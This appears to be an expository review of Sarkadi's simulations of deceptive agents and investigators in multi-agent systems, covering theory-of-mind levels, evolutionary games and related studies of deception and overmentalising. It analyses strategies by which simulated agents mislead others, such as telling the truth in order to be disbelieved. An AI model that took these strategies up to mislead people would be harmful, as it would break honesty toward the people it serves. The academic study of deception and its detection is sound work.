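# Sarkadi's model of deception driving higher-order theory of mind

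## Models of deception and theory of mind before 2023

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. People need it both to cooperate and to deceive, since a liar has to guess how the listener will interpret the lie. Computer scientists who study societies of artificial agents have tried to define this ability precisely enough to run it as a program. One of them, Ştefan Sarkadi, introduced the Evolutionary Deception Game in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023). The game is a simulation in which deceivers compete with investigators of deception. Sarkadi's main finding was that investigators have to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them.

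That simulation builds on two earlier models. The 2019 model describes how a single agent works out what to say to a single target. The 2021 model leaves out this reasoning and tracks how deception spreads through a population. Both belong to a programme that Sarkadi outlined in *Deception* (2018), which proposed letting deceptive agents interact with agents that detect deception and analysing what emerges.

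### Levels of theory of mind

The level of theory of mind is the number of times one mind's model contains another. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, illustrate the levels with a newspaper example. David is at level 0 when he thinks that there is a newspaper on the table, because the thought concerns only the world. He is at level 1 when he thinks that Jessica knows about the newspaper, and at level 2 when he thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows about it. With only two people, David is at level 2 when he considers what Jessica believes about his own beliefs. Psychologists usually speak of orders instead of levels, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues speak of "depth of mentalising". Higher-order theory of mind means level 2 or above.

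Children pass level 1 tests at around four and level 2 tests between five and seven. Arslan and colleagues connect both steps to deceit. At around four, children hiding a toy begin to lay false tracks when they want to mislead the seeker, which takes a level 1 thought about where the seeker will look. Keeping up a strategic lie under questioning is harder because it takes level 2 reasoning about what the listener knows about what the liar knows.

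### What counts as deception

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson, Bordini, McBurney, Parsons and Chapman, 2019) defines deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first agent believes to be false, in order to achieve a further goal. The definition depends on what the deceiver believes, so someone who passes on an honest mistake is not deceiving. A true statement may be deceptive if the listener will draw a false conclusion from it, which is why the paper distinguishes deception from lying. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli) notes that game theory and symbolic AI already have several definitions, and adds one for agents that learn.

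Under the 2019 definition, a deceiver must have a model of the target's mind. A statement's effect depends on what the listener already believes and what they will infer from it, so an agent that knows neither cannot choose a statement for the false belief it will produce. Sarkadi and colleagues do not count a random remark that happens to mislead someone as deception. This is a choice about how to use the word. Simpler creatures or programs may still mislead others without modelling anyone, but the 2019 model does not cover those cases.

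### How the 2019 agent decides what to say

The model has two agents, Donald, who may deceive, and Ivan, who asks the questions. In the paper's worked scenario, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is a possible buyer who wants to know whether a BMW is safe. Donald believes the car is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants Ivan to believe it is worth buying.

Donald starts with some level 1 beliefs about Ivan: that Ivan does not know whether the car is safe, and that Ivan would conclude it is worth buying if Ivan believed it was safe. Donald then simulates giving each available answer. For "safe", Donald assumes that Ivan will believe the answer, adds it to the list of Ivan's beliefs, and checks whether "I should buy this car" follows. It does, but it would not follow from "not safe". Donald thus works backwards from the belief it wants Ivan to hold to the statement that would produce it.

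This procedure draws on two rival accounts of human theory of mind. According to theory-theory, people understand one another through a set of assumptions that works like a small scientific theory, and Donald's starting beliefs about Ivan play that role. According to simulation theory, people put themselves in the other person's place, as Donald does when it runs through Ivan's inferences. The choice of words follows Information Manipulation Theory 2, a psychological account of deception in which a speaker selects the part of the information that will convey the intended whole, and a listener reconstructs the whole from it.

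So far Donald's picture of Ivan is certain. Uncertainty enters through three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Ivan's trust in what Donald says
- Donald's communicative skill, which here means skill at reading that trust
- Donald's confidence in its own picture of Ivan's mind

Donald multiplies them to estimate the chance of success. Trust and skill come from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which relates the outcome of a deception to social and cognitive constraints on the people involved. The theory also gives weight to the mental effort of keeping a deception going. Sarkadi and colleagues left this cognitive load for later work.

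In the car sale all three numbers are 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The minimum estimate needed to go ahead depends on the deceiver's profile, and is 0.25 for a reckless deceiver and 0.75 for a cautious one. The dealer in the scenario is reckless and therefore says that the car is safe. A cautious dealer would tell the truth unless the three numbers averaged at least roughly 0.91.

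A listener with a credulous profile accepts an answer if trust is at least 0.25, and one with a sceptical profile only if it is at least 0.75. Ivan's profile is sceptical, but trust is 0.8, so Ivan believes the dealer and concludes that the car is worth buying. The model makes a listener whose trust is below the threshold believe the opposite of what it hears, rather than suspend judgement.

The team programmed the model in Jason, a language for agents whose state consists of beliefs, desires and intentions. Jason labels each belief with its source, so an agent told by a seller that a car is safe can also infer that the seller believes it is safe. The team added statements about what another agent believes, does not believe or can infer, and four rules for handling messages. An agent that receives a question answers deceptively if its estimate clears the threshold and truthfully if not. An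 agent that receives an answer stores either the answer or its negation.

Working through every pairing of profiles, the team found an outcome they call unintended deception. In one case, a cautious Donald faces a sceptical Ivan, with trust at 0.4 and the other two numbers at 0.8. The estimated chance of deceiving Ivan is about 0.26, so Donald tells the truth instead. Ivan thinks he is lying, believes the opposite, and so reaches the false conclusion Donald had wanted. In the car sale example, the dealer admits that the car is unsafe, but the buyer doesn't believe him and buys it. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that being sceptical can harm the person who is sceptical.

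That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that distrust means believing the opposite. It would not hold for a listener who could answer "I still don't know". It is also doubtful whether the case meets the paper's own definition, since Donald did not choose the answer in order to mislead. The model takes the three numbers as inputs and has no procedure for deriving them. The team also did not compare the model's behaviour with people's.

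The case still matters for later work because a cleverer Donald could exploit Ivan's scepticism by telling the truth and expecting to be disbelieved. This would take higher-order theory of mind, since Donald would need to reason about what Ivan thinks of Donald's intentions. The 2019 paper named this as future work.

### Evolutionary games and copying

Researchers use agent-based simulations to study whether deceivers prosper, because a model of one conversation cannot show this. These programs give many agents simple rules of behaviour, let them interact repeatedly, and record what happens to the whole population. In an evolutionary game, each agent follows a strategy, and each interaction gives it a payoff that depends on the other agents' strategies. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out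 that this evolution can be either biological or a change in beliefs and norms, as people adopt what works for others.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, describe the version on which the 2021 deception model builds. The program picks two agents at random and compares their payoffs. The first agent adopts the strategy of the second with probability

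1 / (1 + exp(−s × d)),

where d is the second agent's payoff minus the first's, and s is the imitation strength. If s is 0, a coin toss decides. As s grows without limit, agents always copy a better earner and never a worse one. Now and then an agent also switches to a random strategy, which keeps new behaviour coming in after the population has become uniform.

Such a population may or may not settle down. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning none can resist every small group of newcomers who play differently.

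### Deception in a population that shares knowledge

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford, McBurney, Parsons and Rahwan, 2021) treats knowledge as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to supply it. The standard model for this is the public goods game. Five agents, drawn from a population of 100, may each contribute 1 unit to a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally among the five. If all five contribute, each gets 3 units back, for a net gain of 2. An agent that keeps its unit while the other four contribute gains 2.4. Without punishment, each agent therefore does better by free-riding, but if they all do so, the pool stays empty.

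A deceiver in this game is a free-rider who looks like a contributor, because it shares false knowledge where a defector shares none. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) had already given reason to expect this strategy to do well among cooperators. It showed in a simple game that when agents cooperate only with cooperators, cheaters benefit from hiding their cheating. Across 24 primate species, it also found more reported deception in those with more forms of cooperation, although most of the reports are anecdotes.

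The 2021 model has nine strategies. Cooperators pay into the pool, and they also pay a tax that supports the agents who do the policing. Defectors and deceivers pay nothing into the pool. Loners stay out of the game for a small fixed income of 0.3. The other five strategies contribute and police the game in different ways:

- Peer-punishers fine defectors one by one after the game, at a cost for each fine.
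- Pool-punishers pay a fixed sum into a punishment fund before the game, whether or not there turns out to be anyone to punish.
- Investigators, which the paper calls interrogators, question agents and punish the deceivers they catch, but ignore open defectors.
- Peer-hybrids combine investigation with peer punishment.
- Pool-hybrids combine investigation with pool punishment.

Deceivers escape the fines for defection but pay a cost with two parts. The first, cognitive load, rises with the number of agents to fool and falls with the deceiver's skill and with trust, defined as the share of the population that does not openly defect. The second, leakage, is the evidence a deceiver unintentionally reveals, and it rises with the number of investigators. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents defect openly, nobody stays out, and 10 of the rest are investigators. With the paper's standard skill of 0.5, the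 load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, where 0.8 is the penalty for deception. Because only five agents play at a time, the model multiplies the total of 12 by 4/99, so the deceiver pays about 0.48, compared with 1 for a cooperator.

Sarkadi and colleagues compared six games with different mixes of strategies. Each simulation began with a population of defectors and ran for 100,000 rounds, and they averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting. They used two imitation strengths: s = 1000, which they call weak or intermediate, and the limit in which agents always copy the better earner. The table gives the long-run shares of cooperative strategies (including policing) and of free-riders, with loners making up the rest.

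| Game | Policing | Cooperative / free-riding, s = 1000 | Cooperative / free-riding, strongest copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deceivers) | Peer- and pool-punishers | 99% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| 2 | Peer- and pool-punishers | 19.3% / 61.8% | 19.5% / 61.8% |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and investigators | 18.7% / 59.2% | 18.7% / 59.4% |
| 4 | Peer-punishers and investigators | 20.2% / 60.1% | 20.3% / 59.9% |
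| 5 | Pool-hybrids | 13.9% / 60.1% | 13.4% / 60.2% |
| 6 | Peer-hybrids | 27.8% / 49.3% | 77.0% / 15.9% |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers take over almost completely. Once deceivers enter, cooperation collapses and open defection returns. In game 2, defectors make up 32% of the population and deceivers 29%. Adding specialised investigators in game 3 barely helps, since deceivers fall to about 21% but defectors rise to 38%. Only the peer-hybrids restore cooperation, and only when copying is strongest. They then reach 74% of the population and deceivers fall to 6%, though results vary considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points in the hybrids' share.

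The team reads this as a case for decentralised policing, in which members of a community check each other's claims case by case. One reason to be careful with that reading is that peer punishment had an advantage before any deceiver entered the game. Sigmund and colleagues found that peer-punishers beat pool-punishers only when nobody punishes those who contribute to the pool but not to the policing; otherwise, pool-punishers win. The 2021 model replaces that punishment with the fixed tax, so it compares the two institutions under the condition that favours peer punishment.

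The other difficulty is that s = 1000 is strong, not weak, under the copying formula given earlier. A payoff advantage of just 0.01 raises the probability of copying above 99.99%. If the 2021 simulations use the same formula, the jump from 27.8% to 77% in game 6 must come from very small payoff differences, and it is hard to say what these would correspond to in a real society.

The deceivers' communicative skill matters more than any of the institutions. When Sarkadi and colleagues raised it to its maximum, deception became the stable strategy even against peer-hybrids, because load and leakage in the cost formula both contain the factor (1 − skill) and fall to zero as skill approaches 1. Harsher penalties helped the peer-hybrids considerably, but in game 5 the penalty had to exceed 800, a thousand times its standard value, before cooperation began to recover.

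In this model, the researchers set one skill value for all deceivers. Agents hold no beliefs about other agents' beliefs, so investigators cannot improve by reasoning more deeply about what a deceiver expects. The agents in the 2019 model do hold such beliefs, but they reason only to level 1 and do not evolve through selection in a population. Other researchers were studying whether deeper reasoning helps in settings such as negotiation, including de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. For deception, it was still unknown whether deceivers or investigators would benefit from deeper reasoning if agents could copy it as readily as any other strategy, and whether the depth of reasoning would ever stop increasing.

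## The 2023 simulation of deceivers and investigators

Sarkadi took up this problem in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, published in October 2023 at the IEEE International Conference on Autonomic Computing and Self-Organizing Systems (ACSOS). The paper examines how theory of mind affects deception among self-organising agents under evolutionary pressure. Sarkadi wrote it alone, but wrote the 2019 car-dealer paper with Panisson, Bordini, McBurney, Parsons and Chapman.

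### What Sarkadi found

Agents in the Evolutionary Deception Game differ in their level of theory of mind as well as in whether they deceive or investigate. Sarkadi reports four main findings:

- Higher levels of theory of mind affect deceivers and investigators differently.
- Investigators need to be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them.
- The result is a dominance cycle, in which each strategy gives way to another and none wins for good. Sarkadi also calls this an arms race in theory of mind.
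- Social learning, in which agents copy others who do better, affects which strategies dominate, and so does population size.

Sarkadi's abstract describes these findings but does not give the payoffs, the number of levels, the updating rule, the population sizes, the number of runs, or the size and direction of the effects.

Sarkadi concludes that theory of mind is "both the solution to agent deception, as well as its defence", which presumably means that the same ability helps both deceivers and the agents they try to deceive. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) explain more clearly that theory of mind allows agents to outreason deceivers, but also puts pressure on deceivers to get better at reasoning about minds.

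The one-level rule follows partly from the way levels are counted. A level 1 deceiver has a model of what its target thinks. To work out the deceiver's plan, an investigator needs to model the deceiver's model of the target, which is level 2 by definition. Alon and colleagues describe the same limit in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), where lower-level agents are formally incapable of accurately inferring what higher-level agents intend.

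The definition does not establish whether an extra level of reasoning is an advantage in a population. Deeper reasoning may take more resources, opponents vary, and a successful strategy may fail once others adapt to it.

### An illustration with two boxes

A simple game, not taken from Sarkadi's paper, shows why one more level of theory of mind can be enough to win. An item is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The deceiver knows which one and points to a box. The investigator then opens one box and wins if the item is inside. Otherwise the deceiver wins.

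- A level 0 investigator thinks about the boxes and not about the deceiver's mind. It takes the pointing at face value and opens the box indicated.
- A level 1 deceiver expects the investigator to do this, so it points to the empty box.
- A level 2 investigator expects the deceiver to point to the empty box, so it opens the other one.
- A level 3 deceiver expects the investigator to open the other box, so it points to the box with the item.
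- A level 4 investigator expects the deceiver to point truthfully, so it opens the box indicated.

Each agent at level 1 or above beats the agent one level below because it correctly predicts that agent's move and chooses the best reply.

The level 3 deceiver is still deceiving when it points to the right box, because it expects the investigator to disbelieve it. A car dealer who reasoned more deeply than the one in the 2019 model could use the same trick on a sceptical buyer.

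The picture changes when agents meet opponents other than the ones they expect:

| | Level 1 deceiver (points to the empty box) | Level 3 deceiver (points to the item) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 investigator (opens the box indicated) | Deceiver wins | Investigator wins |
| Level 2 investigator (opens the other box) | Investigator wins | Deceiver wins |
| Level 4 investigator (opens the box indicated) | Deceiver wins | Investigator wins |

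The level 4 investigator loses to the level 1 deceiver, although it is three levels higher. It assumes it is facing a level 3 deceiver, so it trusts the pointing, as a level 0 investigator would. The level 0 investigator beats the level 3 deceiver this way without understanding the deceiver's plan. Because there are only two boxes, the moves repeat every four levels. An investigator wins if it is one level above the deceiver, loses if three above, and wins again if five above.

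### Estimating the opponent's level

The level 4 investigator could avoid this mistake by estimating what kind of opponent it faces, as the agents in *How much does it help to know* do. Each additional order of theory of mind gives these agents another hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and they compare the hypotheses with what the opponent actually does.

In the two-box game, a level 4 investigator with this ability would keep two predictions in mind: that a level 1 deceiver will point to the empty box, and that a level 3 deceiver will point to the item. If the deceiver points to the empty box three times in a row, only the level 1 prediction has been right, so the investigator should start opening the box the deceiver doesn't point to. Keeping track of both predictions lets the investigator deal with either kind of deceiver.

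This method only works if the investigator meets the same deceiver repeatedly and finds out each time where the item was. When it meets strangers, it has to rely on how common each kind of deceiver is. If 60% of deceivers are at level 1 and 40% at level 3, an investigator that always opens the box the deceiver didn't point to wins 60% of the time, and one that always trusts the pointing wins 40%. The mix of deceivers changes as agents copy each other, so the investigator would have to keep updating its estimate.

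An investigator can also ignore the pointing and toss a coin. It then wins half the time against every deceiver, however deeply the deceiver reasons, but it cannot do better than that even against a deceiver whose behaviour is easy to predict.

In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon identifies two main problems with using theory of mind: having the correct model of the other agent, and adapting one's level of reasoning to the opponent and the situation. The second problem affects how to read Sarkadi's result, because his phrase "one level higher" could mean exactly one level higher or at least one. If each agent in the Evolutionary Deception Game always assumes an opponent one level below itself, investigators may need to be exactly one level higher, as in the two-box game. If agents can estimate their opponents' levels, being at least one level higher may be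 enough.

### A cycle or an escalation

The same distinction affects whether reasoning would keep getting deeper. Suppose agents in a large population play the two-box game and copy those who do well. At first all the investigators are at level 0, so level 1 deceivers spread. Level 2 investigators then replace the level 0 investigators, which allows level 3 deceivers to spread. Once level 3 deceivers are common, level 4 investigators do well against them, but so do level 0 investigators, because they make the same move. If deeper reasoning has any disadvantage, however small, the level 0 investigators do better and the population returns to its starting point.

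Reasoning in this population gets deeper for a while and then shallower. For it to keep getting deeper, level 4 investigators would need an advantage over level 0 investigators, which the ability to estimate a deceiver's level could provide. When both kinds of deceiver are present, a level 4 investigator that can tell them apart beats both, while a level 0 investigator beats only one. This advantage would still have to outweigh the extra reasoning effort.

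Sarkadi uses "dominance cycle" and "arms race" for the same pattern, although a cycle can return to where it began, while an arms race normally means that both sides keep building up. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, interpret the finding as "a reciprocal escalation", in which a deceiver operates one level above its target and an investigator must model how the deceiver is modelling it. They also note that, according to behavioural models, people mostly reason at level 1 or 2. Escalation among people would therefore probably stop early.

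The strength of imitation in social learning could affect such a cycle, because weak imitation lets a strategy spread even if it is no better than its rivals.

Chance matters more in small populations. If all strategies do equally well and agents never switch at random, a strategy that begins with a single agent has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over a population of N agents, which is 10% for 10 agents and 0.1% for 1,000. Chance can also eliminate a strategy that the cycle depends on. In a related game with 900 agents, Song and colleagues found that when agents could not switch to a random strategy, most runs cycled for a time before a single strategy took over. A random switching rate of one in 100,000 was enough to keep the cycle visible in the long run.

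### Does deception drive the emergence of higher levels?

The paper's subtitle is *Deception Drives the Emergence of Higher-level Theory-of-Mind in Agent Societies*. "Emergence" could mean that agents develop an ability none of them had before. It could also mean that an ability some agents already have, or can switch to, becomes more common.

The second meaning fits the simulation better. Sarkadi describes the game as a model of societies whose agents have different levels of theory of mind, which suggests that the levels were among the strategies available from the start. In such an evolutionary game, copying and random switching can only spread strategies the modeller has listed. The simulation can therefore show that competition favours higher levels under certain conditions, but showing how the ability arises would require a model in which agents build their own ways of representing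 other minds.

It is also unclear how much reasoning the agents do. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a simulation of emergent behaviour can model the costs and benefits of communication instead of every cognitive process behind what agents say. In such a simulation, an agent's level of theory of mind may be a label that determines its payoffs, without any nested beliefs.

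The claim that deception drives higher-order theory of mind is causal. Testing it would require running the same agents, with the same levels of theory of mind, in a setting without deception to see whether higher levels spread there too. Sarkadi's abstract mentions only deceivers and investigators of deception, and no such comparison.

Other models give reason to doubt that deception is necessary for theory of mind to evolve. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game and taking the larger share of a pot or passing to let the pot grow. Each player benefits from predicting how long the other will keep passing, but they send each other no messages. Strategies that reason a limited number of steps ahead still evolved and flourished, provided that agents could make reasoning mistakes and were tempted by higher gains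 from waiting. The need to predict another player's moves can therefore be enough to favour some theory of mind. However, the reasoning that evolved was limited, so deception might still be what favours the higher levels.

Deception may not be sufficient either. In the model in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), players at a higher cognitive level can deceive players at a lower one, and the assumptions about how deception works clearly favor the higher-level players. Even so, in generic games (roughly, those with no exact ties in payoffs), everyone in any stable state has the lowest cognitive level and plays the same efficient actions.

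This does not contradict Sarkadi's result, because in a population that keeps cycling, higher levels can spread for part of a cycle even if no population could be stable at those levels. But it does show that the subtitle is too general, because whether deception favours deeper reasoning depends on the payoffs, on what deceivers can do, and on whether the population reaches a stable state.

### Agents that want to do better than others

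An agent that reasons less deeply than a deceiver may still be able to protect itself. Alon and colleagues designed an agent that checks its predictions about its opponent. If they are failing, the agent stops trying to work out what the opponent is thinking and switches to a fixed policy. In games where both sides can gain, Alon explains, this policy is a "grim trigger": the agent refuses to cooperate from then on. The prospect of losing all future cooperation can deter a deceiver with a higher level of theory of mind.

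According to Song and colleagues, the 2023 paper shows that this kind of defence works only if agents care solely about their own payoffs. If agents care about doing better than others, deception becomes the optimal strategy. Song and colleagues add that deceivers who are willing to accept a loss to harm others are probably impossible to deter.

A small example, again not from the paper, shows why. Two agents can trade for five rounds, and honest trade earns each of them 2 per round. If one cheats in the first round, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing, but the victim then refuses to trade again. An agent that cares about its own payoff will trade honestly, because 10 is more than 3. An agent that cares about relative payoff will cheat, because cheating gives it a lead of 3 and honest trade gives it no lead. Each agent loses 8 when the victim refuses to trade, so the refusal doesn't reduce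 the cheater's lead.

Other punishments could still deter cheating. If the victim could give up 0.5 to fine the cheater 4, the cheater would finish with −1 and the victim with −0.5. Because the cheater would end up behind, even an agent that cared only about relative payoff would have a reason to stay honest. How hard it is to deter such deceivers therefore depends on whether punishment lowers their payoff more than the punisher's.

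The evidence for this limit may not come from the 2023 simulation. Sarkadi's abstract does not mention relative payoff, and Song and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Sarkadi and Peter Lewis with a very similar finding, that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others. Sarkadi is a co-author of the 2026 paper, so its account of the earlier work deserves some weight, but the 2024 paper may be the better source for this point.

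Relative payoff can matter even if no agent aims for it, because agents that learn socially compare their payoffs with others'. Suppose a deceiver loses 1 to make its victim lose 3. In a population of two, the victim sees that the deceiver is 2 ahead and may copy it, so the deceiver's strategy could spread. But in a population of 100, the other 98 agents have lost nothing and are ahead of both, so the victim is much more likely to meet and copy one of them.

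## Whether deeper reasoning keeps paying

If deceivers and investigators can each gain an advantage by reasoning one level deeper, both should keep adding levels until the extra effort outweighs the benefit. Several simulations suggest that agents often stop early, in some cases even though deeper reasoning carries no penalty.

### Four competitive games

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, social intelligence evolved because it helps individuals deceive and manipulate others. To test whether this could explain higher-order theory of mind, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had simulated agents play four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

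- Rock-paper-scissors.
- Elemental rock-paper-scissors, which has five moves, each losing to exactly one other.
- Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, which has five moves, each losing to two others.
- Limited Bidding, in which both players hold five tokens worth 1 to 5. They each bid one token per round, the higher token wins the round, and nobody can use a token twice.

A player who moves at random breaks even on average in all four games. To do better, an agent has to find a pattern in its opponent's play. A level 0 agent expects the opponent to repeat past moves, and a level 1 agent works out what it would do in the opponent's place. Each agent has a learning speed between 0 and 1, which sets how much the latest move counts. At a speed of 0.6, an agent that gave "paper" a 30% chance raises this to 72% after seeing the opponent play it once.

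Opponents played each other 20 times in a row, or 50 in Limited Bidding. The table shows how agents did against opponents one level below them.

| Pairing | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 against level 0 | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Level 2 against level 1 | Wins by slightly less | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
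| Level 3 against level 2 | Wins narrowly, and can lose to a slow learner | Barely wins |
| Level 4 against level 3 | The faster learner wins | No advantage |

Rock-paper-scissors allows only three different predictions, so deep reasoning might have no new move left to predict, as happens with two boxes. The elemental version adds two moves to test this explanation, but level 3 agents still won only narrowly.

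De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small gain to the losing agent's changes in strategy, which make it hard to exploit. When a level 2 agent meets a level 3 agent, its predictions start to fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a level 0 agent. The level 3 agent responds by playing like a level 1 agent. The level 2 agent can predict this, so its confidence returns and the cycle repeats.

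When de Weerd and colleagues widened the gap to more than one level, the deeper agent did about as well as it had with a one-level gap. Agents that can estimate their opponents' levels therefore don't need to reason exactly one level above them.

### Competition and cooperation

De Weerd and colleagues compared pairs of agents rather than evolving a population. A trait with even a narrow advantage can take over a population if nothing offsets that advantage. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, therefore put theory-of-mind levels 0 to 4 under selection in two games.

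In hide and seek, two players each choose one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. The team ran each of the 25 pairings of levels 500 times, with 512 rounds per run, and used the average payoffs to calculate which levels would spread.

In hide and seek, deeper reasoners beat shallower ones, but gained less as the gap in levels widened. From level 2 upwards, an agent also has to learn how deeply its opponent reasons, which makes its predictions less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost". It was too small to stop the deepest reasoners from taking over. Level 0 died out first, followed by levels 1, 2 and 3, leaving only level 4.

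Pure competition therefore selected the deepest reasoning available, and the model cannot show whether the climb would have continued past level 4. The result also seems to disagree with de Weerd and colleagues, who found almost no benefit at that level. The hide-and-seek matches were much longer, giving agents more time to work out their opponents, and the agents in the two models learn in different ways. Neither model penalizes deeper reasoning, and a small penalty per level could cancel a small advantage.

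In battle of the sexes, by contrast, reasoning beyond level 2 brought no benefit, and level 1 agents did best of all when their partner reasoned more deeply. The population settled at about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2. When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, level 4 dominated only while cooperation stayed below a threshold, which was lower in longer matches. Evolution can thus favour limited depth even if deeper reasoning carries no biological burden, such as a larger brain, but only if agents cooperate often enough.

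Each population settled into a single stable mix, whereas Sarkadi's simulation produced a dominance cycle. One possible reason is that no shallow strategy in hide and seek beats the deepest one. But in the two-box game, a level 0 investigator beats a level 3 deceiver, which allows shallow reasoning to return.

### A buyer who feigns interest

Players in these games have no private information to lie about. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a buyer has some. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit, and then sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

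The team's scale starts at −1, for an agent with no model of the other agent. A level 0 seller already infers what the buyer wants, which would count as level 1 in the newspaper example. Levels in this and the following studies are therefore numbered about one lower than elsewhere.

A level −1 buyer treats the two choices separately. If it walks 8 steps to an apple, a level 0 seller infers that it values apples at 8 or more and sets a price just below 8. A level 1 buyer foresees this inference and sometimes takes the fruit it likes less.

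Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. If buyers make no random errors, the payoffs work out roughly as follows:

| First choice | Value minus distance | Price of the orange later | Gain from buying it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (honest) | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple (feigned interest) | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A level 2 seller expects this trick. When the apple is very close, every level 1 buyer takes it, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and ignores it. The seller still takes notice when a buyer walks to the more distant fruit, because faking that preference requires a longer walk.

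The level 3 buyer can deceive only in small ways when the fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise has to act much like a level 1 buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this one. The number of planning problems, however, grows quickly. With three possible models of an agent, a level 2 agent has 9 to solve and a level 3 agent has 27.

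The seller's success fits Sarkadi's rule, since a level 2 seller defends itself against a level 1 buyer. But the seller doesn't need to reason above level 2, because a deceiver gains little from a signal that its target ignores. The game may exaggerate this effect, because the buyer's only strategic move is a choice between two fruits. A buyer with more moves might find more ways to deceive.

### Overmentalising

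Deep reasoning can also do harm when it becomes overmentalising, which means reading more strategy into someone's behaviour than is there. If a friend doesn't wave back at you in the street, they may not have seen you, but you might conclude that they ignored you on purpose, or even that they followed you there to upset you. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated overmentalising with a repeated ultimatum game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*.

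In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. There are two kinds of level −1 sender. One makes random offers. The other starts near zero, raises its offer after a refusal, up to a fixed limit, and lowers it after an acceptance.

A level 0 receiver can usually tell from the first offer whether a sender is random or responds to refusals. It refuses a responsive sender until the offers improve, but accepts what it can get from a random sender, because refusing would have no effect. A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept. The receiver never becomes suspicious, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers.

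A level 2 receiver sees through this pretence and gets a better deal by posing as someone harder to please. However, it does worse with simple senders. It takes about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level 0 receiver, because it suspects a trick.

The level 2 receiver makes a worse mistake with the simple sender that responds to refusals. This sender's low offers don't fit the receiver's model of a level 1 deceiver, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts them. The sender only raises its offers after a refusal, so the receiver never discovers its mistake.

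Alon and colleagues propose overmentalising as a mechanism behind paranoia, which researchers have often linked to poor theory of mind. The delay in trusting a random sender fits that proposal. The larger loss looks more like helplessness, since the receiver gives up on influencing a sender it could easily influence. The study has no patient data.

The mistake also depends on which types of opponent an agent considers. A level 2 receiver in this model considers level 1 senders and random ones, but not the simple sender that responds to refusals. Agents in the models by de Weerd and colleagues and by Devaine and colleagues consider all lower levels, which should protect them from much of this loss.

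### Whether this contradicts the arms race

Alon contrasts these findings with Sarkadi's "cognitive" arms race, writing that "my work shows a different pattern", in which theory of mind can lead agents to harm themselves.

Alon's findings conflict with Sarkadi's model if an arms race means that reasoning keeps getting deeper, but not if it means a cycle in which different strategies take turns dominating. Alon's studies pair agents whose levels of reasoning stay fixed, while in Sarkadi's model strategies spread through a population. If deep reasoners do badly against simple opponents, they should lose ground when simple opponents are common and recover when deceivers are common. Overmentalising could therefore help keep a cycle going.

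Another difference is that Sarkadi's deceivers and investigators are adversaries, whereas the sender and receiver in the other game both gain from an agreement. A receiver who misjudges a harmless sender therefore loses money that both could have had.

### An alarm for deception the agent cannot understand

Theory of mind can fail as a defence for other reasons. As Alon, Barnby and colleagues report in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi showed in 2023 that deceivers thrive when they can exploit fixed ways of playing, biased learning or irrationality. Reasoning one level deeper does not by itself remove any of these weaknesses. The 2023 analysis assumed that victims could, up to a point, use theory of mind to recognise a deceiver's intentions, whereas *ℵ-IPOMDP*, which Sarkadi co-wrote, deals with victims who cannot.

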